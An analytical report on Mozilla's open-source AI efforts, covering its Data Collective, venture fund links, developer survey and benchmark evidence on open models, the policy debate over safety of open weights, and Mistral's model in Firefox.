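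The Mozilla Data Collective's test version opened in September 2025 with more than 300 datasets in 286 languages, according to the Mozilla Foundation. A year later, when the Collective announced its $5 million funding round, it had data in more than 450 languages and had passed its target for annualised revenue. Annualised revenue projects a short period of sales over a whole year, so it is weaker evidence than a year of actual sales.

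Giving communities this choice can conflict with open-source AI in the strict sense. If a community restricts who may see its recordings, a developer who trains a model on them cannot publish all of the training data. Lelapa's licence raises the same difficulty. Mozilla can defend both the choice and the licence by arguing that people who supply data should have a say in its use, but a model that gives them that say cannot always be completely open.

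While these projects grew, Mozilla confirmed in November 2024 that it was cutting 30% of the Foundation's workforce. It would not tell Silicon Republic how many jobs that was (*Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*, 2024), but Tech.co's *Mozilla Foundation Makes Lay Offs for Second Time in 2024* (2024) put the staff at about 120, which would mean roughly 36 jobs. The executive director, Nabiha Syed, told staff by email that the advocacy and global programmes divisions would close.

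Mozilla disputed that it had given up on advocacy. A spokesman told Engadget (2024) that advocacy remained "a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and that the Foundation was rethinking its approach. That can be true despite the closure, because an organisation can campaign without a separate campaigns division. But the Foundation closed the division seven months before Mozilla wrote in its strategy that resources should shift from warning about technology to building it, so the Foundation had begun that shift before the plan existed.

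### Testing the links

Mozilla presents its organisations as parts of one effort, and several have worked together or shared people.

| Link | Date | What they shared |
|---|---|---|
| Credo AI's founder, Navrina Singh, sat on Mozilla.ai's first board | March 2023 | A person |
| Pindo's founder, Remy Muhire, is a former Mozilla Fellow who kept working on Common Voice | By late 2024 | A person and a dataset |
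| Filament and Builders extended a Mozilla software toolkit | By late 2024 | Code |
| Transformer Lab joined Builders, then appeared among the fund's startups | 2024 and 2025 | A team and its software |
| Mozilla planned experiments with Flower | June 2025 | No announced result |
| Mozilla.ai took over llamafile from Builders | Late 2025 | Code |
| Amy Keating sits on the boards of the fund and the Data Collective | 2026 | A person |

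People connected to more than one of these organizations can pass on advice and introductions, but outsiders would find this hard to verify. Singh's seat gave Mozilla.ai access to the head of an AI governance company when it was choosing its first projects, but it is not evidence that Mozilla.ai used Credo AI's software. Muhire's link is more substantial because he kept working on a Mozilla dataset, and Pindo needs speech technology for a language that Common Voice could help with. Neither company appears to have said whether Common Voice recordings were used in the bank's voice agent.

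Filament and Builders worked together to extend UniFFI, a toolkit that lets programmers reuse code written in the language Rust. Their extension makes it work with React Native, a popular system for making phone apps. Other developers can use the result, but UniFFI is a general programming tool with no particular connection to AI.

Transformer Lab is better evidence for Mozilla's idea that its AI efforts reinforce one another. The team, which makes an application for training and testing language models, was one of the 14 Builders projects in 2024. A year later, Mozilla Festival's *Mozilla Ventures Startups* listed it among the companies on show, which suggests that the fund had invested. In April 2026, *Mozilla's open source AI alliance is taking on Big Tech* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Mozilla was working with Transformer Lab and Mila on alternatives to the big companies' AI. Mozilla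 therefore found the team through a small Builders grant, before the fund was involved, and kept working with it for almost two years. But Builders seems to have stopped taking applicants.

Commercial use would be the strongest link, but none has come to light. None of the model providers and coding agents shown on Otari's home page appears to be a fund company. A startup can use any-llm without telling anyone, so there may be unpublicised cases, but Mozilla has had since 2025 to find one and has good reason to advertise any it knows about.

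The fund and Mozilla.ai may have backed competing products. Mozilla.ai calls Otari a "control plane" for companies' use of language models, and Fiddler used the same term for its AI agent software when it raised $30 million in January 2026. A company could buy both, since Otari concentrates on choosing models and limiting costs, and Fiddler on monitoring and security. But both help businesses supervise their AI, and Fiddler has far more money to expand.

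### What the founders say

The fullest account from founders the fund has backed is a collection of 16 essays that followed their November 2025 gathering in Barcelona. According to Mozilla's summary, the founders argue that open source helps a startup win trust, that communities take years to build, and that the wrong investors can weaken a company's mission. The last point flatters the fund, and founders have a reason to be polite about an investor. Mozilla also chose what to include in the summary, and companies that had failed were unlikely to attend the gathering.

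Mozilla sometimes describes the founders differently from how they describe themselves. Its January 2026 report puts Anna Spitznagel, a co-founder of Trail, first in a list of "rebels", although Trail has had reservations about the label. Trail sells AI governance software to cautious businesses, so it may not gain much from looking rebellious. It can share Mozilla's values and accept its money without wanting to join a campaign against the largest AI companies.

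The founders' complaint about customers is more convincing, because it doesn't flatter anyone. They say the biggest obstacle is that large organisations choose the biggest supplier out of fear, because nobody loses a job for doing so. To compete, a startup needs dull features such as single sign-on, controls over what each employee can do, and logs that an auditor can check. Otari now offers access controls and a record of every request, so Mozilla.ai could have learned something useful about its customers from the gathering. Mozilla doesn't appear to have said whether it did.

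## Mozilla's public case for open-source AI, tested against surveys and benchmarks

Mozilla argues that people and organisations should own the AI they depend on instead of renting it from a few large companies, and that open AI will win once it is as easy to use as closed AI. Surveys and benchmarks support much of this. Most developers who build with AI already use open models, and on many tests those models are only months behind the best closed ones. But most of the popular open models come from China, and better tools would fix only some of the problems that developers report.

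### Owners, not renters

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, made the company's case for open-source AI in *Owners, not renters* (January 2026). He expects AI agents to come between people and the rest of the internet, filtering information and negotiating for their users. If a few companies own those agents, he argues, their customers will be like tenants whose landlord can change the terms at any time. The leading companies already combine their own applications, models, data and computing power, and each strengthens the others. For example, people produce data when they use an application, and the company uses that data to improve its model, which attracts more users.

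Krikorian attributes the success of closed AI to convenience. A developer who sends one request to a major provider gets the model, hosting, safety filters and billing together, and Krikorian admits he has done this himself on late-night projects. A developer who prefers open AI has to assemble the same things from dozens of separate projects. Krikorian thinks better open tools would change developers' habits, as they did on the web, where free programs such as Linux and the Apache server became easier to use than their commercial rivals.

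He names four areas where a push could still make a difference, but he assigns only two of them to a particular Mozilla organisation.

| Area | What Krikorian wants | Who is to act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer experience | Open tools as simple as one request to a closed model | Mozilla.ai |
| Data | Licensed data whose contributors share in its value | Mozilla Data Collective |
| Models | Smaller, specialised models that more groups can afford to build | No one named |
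| Computing power | Access to more machines and more providers | No one named |

The fund fills a little of the gap through its stakes in Nous Research, which develops models, and Flower, which spreads training across many machines. But Krikorian calls computing power the "choke point", and Mozilla mostly depends on others to provide it.

The comparison with Linux is more convincing for tools than for models. A programmer with an ordinary computer could fix a fault in Linux and share the change. Training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power, and the public usually gets one company's finished product, which outsiders can adapt but can't rebuild. Linux also didn't stop Amazon, Google and Microsoft from dominating cloud computing, and all three run it in their data centres.

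Mozilla's president, Surman (2026), makes a more political case in *Mozilla President*, an opinion article for Fortune. He calls for an open-source coalition of "middle powers" such as Canada and the European Union, the "rebel alliance" of the headline. His best example is the US government's suspension of access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, which alarmed governments and companies abroad. A country running an open-weights model on its own computers would not have faced that problem. He also cites research that values open-source technology at more than $8.8 trillion, but that research is about ordinary software, so it is weak evidence that these countries can build competitive AI.

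### From trying a model to shipping it

The main evidence for Krikorian's claim about convenience is *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which Mozilla published in July and updated in September. In the report, "open" means open weights unless otherwise specified. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the best-known definition of open source, asks for. Krikorian has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

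SlashData, a market research firm, surveyed 1,494 developers for Mozilla in May 2026. All of them were adding AI to their applications, so the results don't describe developers in general. In *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, the firm reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

Of the developers using open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. The gap is smaller across the whole survey because more developers used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%). About 40% of all respondents had an open model in production, and about 45% had a closed one.

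SlashData also compared companies of different sizes, using answers from 954 professional developers. At businesses with 2 to 50 employees, 54% of those using closed models had them in production, compared with 73% at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The figure for open models stayed between 53% and 57% across all company sizes. SlashData argues that if a lack of money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would do better with open models too, so the tools must be at fault.

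Bad tools could reasonably explain why businesses put open models into production less often than closed ones, but so could the way bigger companies choose suppliers. Small businesses have the least time to struggle with bad tools, yet they put open models into production about as often as closed ones. The gap is almost entirely in bigger companies, which tend to have strict security reviews and existing contracts with large suppliers. Mozilla notes that closed providers include recognised security and privacy certifications by default, which fits what founders in the fund's portfolio said about cautious customers. Better software would help with security reviews, but small suppliers would still be less well known than large ones.

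### Would better tools fix it?

The obstacles to using open models that developers named most often were computing costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling (23%). Even if the 1,411 people who answered were a random sample, each figure would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, so their exact order means little. These respondents probably include former users, since 79% of the full sample would be only about 1,180 people.

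Better tools could reduce the problems of maintenance and deployment. Computing costs are harder to reduce. A gateway such as Otari can send easy requests to a cheaper model, but somebody still has to pay for the chips. Software can only partly solve compliance, because a company may need a certificate, or a supplier that accepts legal responsibility, as well as good logs.

The answers from people who gave up on open models are better evidence for Mozilla's view. These people named cost and compliance about as often as those who kept using open models, but named operational problems more often. Developers may therefore tolerate problems with cost and compliance, but stop using open models because of the daily work of running them. The survey can't establish this, because it relies on people's own accounts of why they stopped.

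Only 17% said open models weren't good enough. This supports Krikorian's claim that quality is no longer the main problem, though developers who also use closed models can send them their hardest tasks, and so have little reason to complain about open ones. Mozilla also has a commercial interest in the finding, since Mozilla.ai sells the sort of tools the report recommends.

### How far behind open models are

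Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete in half of their attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. The length of the tasks that closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If the best closed model could do a 12-hour task, an open one could do a task of about seven hours.

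Mozilla found that open models were improving faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is unreliable because Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and a single strong closed model could change it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reached a similar estimate with a different method. It combines many tests into one score and checks when closed models first matched the best open one. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. Open models' average lag behind closed ones since January 2026 was four months.

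Newer results are consistent with this, at least for coding. At the end of November, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, put the lag at two to five months, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On a software engineering test, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model.

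Most open models were far behind on a test of scientific work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most other open models scored below 10%. In its own report, Mozilla also found that open models had weaknesses in professional work and long documents. In professional work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. An average lag of four months is therefore a poor guide for a company that needs a model for one particular job.

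Mozilla's price comparisons involve different closed models. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index at 60% of the price, and two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. These figures are consistent if Fable 5 cost about twice as much as the leader.

These are list prices per unit of text, and a model that needs more text to finish a job can cost more than its price suggests. 凤凰网 lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million units of output and Fable 5 at $50, which makes the open model about 91% cheaper. In the software engineering test, the newer GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task and Fable 5 cost $13.41, which is still a large saving of about 70%. But DeepSeek raised its output prices in August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, so customers can't assume that open models will always be so cheap.

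### Who makes the open models

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. The ranking exaggerates how popular open models are overall because it omits companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It is better evidence of which open models developers choose.

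American open models also rely on Chinese work. Adaptations of Chinese models were the largest group among the open models with over 100 billion parameters that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarises an earlier Hugging Face report. Some of these adaptations only converted a model's format or made it run on different chips.

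This is awkward for Surman, who wants AI that reflects voices from outside both Silicon Valley and China's AI labs. It also supports the warning in Mozilla's strategy that new open models could stop being released. Developers could keep using the versions they had already downloaded, but those would fall behind as closed models improved.

Developers have a financial reason to stop releasing open models. In July Mozilla reported that open models accounted for about a third of AI use and 4% of revenue. On those figures, they earned roughly a twelfth as much as closed models for the same amount of use. Some companies have other reasons to publish weights, such as selling chips or winning influence, but those reasons could change.

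The supply of open models has since become somewhat more varied. Meta, Nvidia, Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection released notable open models in autumn 2026. But computing power remains concentrated. About half of the leading models on Hugging Face have no information about their training hardware, and Nvidia hardware accounts for roughly four-fifths of the rest. A middle power could own a copy of a model and still depend on an American company for the chips to run the next version.

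### The safety objection

A company that offers a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer or repair a fault for everyone at once. A company that publishes weights gives up most of that control. It can't recall downloaded copies, which protects customers from losing access but also lets criminals keep using the model. Anyone with the right skills can also retrain a copy to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

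This dispute reached US policy in 2026. Columbia SIPA's *Openness as Antidote* describes an open letter of 24 July in which dozens of technology companies asked the government not to restrict open models prematurely and said they preferred targeted legal and commercial measures. Krikorian writes that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

Mozilla's evidence that open models are catching up strengthens the safety objection. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability and open models follow four months later, society has about four months to prepare before people can use that ability without safeguards. Open models' poor results in science suggest that the delay may be longer for some of the most worrying abilities, though a single test is weak evidence.

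Mozilla's reply comes from a project with Columbia University that began with a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. Surman and others later published their framework in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Surman explains that the framework treats openness as a matter of degree. For example, a developer might publish code with little documentation, and each such choice affects what outsiders can inspect and change. The framework also bases risk assessments on the whole system, including the filters, monitoring and rules around a model.

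This works well for a hospital or bank that wants to use AI responsibly, since a model with strong controls around it may be safer than a supposedly safer one without them. It works much less well when the user intends to cause harm, because that user chooses the system around the downloaded weights and can leave out every filter. The framework also avoids recommending a correct level of openness, so it gives regulators useful terms for describing a release but no rule for deciding when one is too dangerous.

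Openness has safety benefits that a ban would remove. Researchers can examine and modify an open-weights model in ways that a closed provider may not allow. At the latest three major AI conferences, papers that used only open-weights models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网. Surman also argues that transparency can make AI safe "by design". Few popular open models are transparent enough for that, since outsiders can't see what their developers trained them on. Even a fully documented model could be misused.

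### Can small companies reduce concentration?

Mozilla Ventures backs small companies partly to give large ones more competition. But if Google or Microsoft bought one of them, Mozilla could earn a good return while the market became more concentrated. The fund could rarely block such a sale, and a large company that didn't want to buy could copy the product and give it away.

An independent business can change hands quickly, as when the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026. Stripe doesn't develop leading AI models, so the sale may not strengthen the companies Mozilla worries about, but developers who valued OpenRouter's independence had no say in it.

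Open-source startups offer some protection, because a buyer can't withdraw code that the public already has a licence to use. Other developers could continue the project if they had the money and skill. The fund's governance companies offer less protection where their products are closed.

Small companies can also help without displacing large ones. Krikorian writes that open alternatives keep "everyone honest", and a customer who can leave can bargain better. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or roughly two-thirds a year. Open models probably contributed, but so did better chips and competition among closed providers.

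### Mistral in Firefox

Krikorian's four areas leave out distribution to the public, where Mozilla has an advantage that few open-source groups can match. In September 2026 Mozilla announced that Mistral Small 4, a model from the French company Mistral, would be available to users in the United States, Canada and France through Smart Window, a test version of an AI assistant in Firefox. Users can still choose other models. Mistral, which summed up the reasoning as "open technology needs open distribution", expected Britain and Germany to follow later in the year.

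The partnership puts Mozilla's position into practice. Google can put its own AI in Chrome, but Mistral has no major browser, so Firefox gives Mistral a way to reach consumers. Mozilla chose the model partly because it can handle several languages, which fits Surman's hope for AI that serves people outside the United States and China.

Firefox users, however, use Mistral's model as a service and rely on an agreement that Mistral won't retain their data. They can switch to another provider, but they don't become owners in Krikorian's sense. Neither company appears to have disclosed whether one pays the other or how many people use Smart Window.
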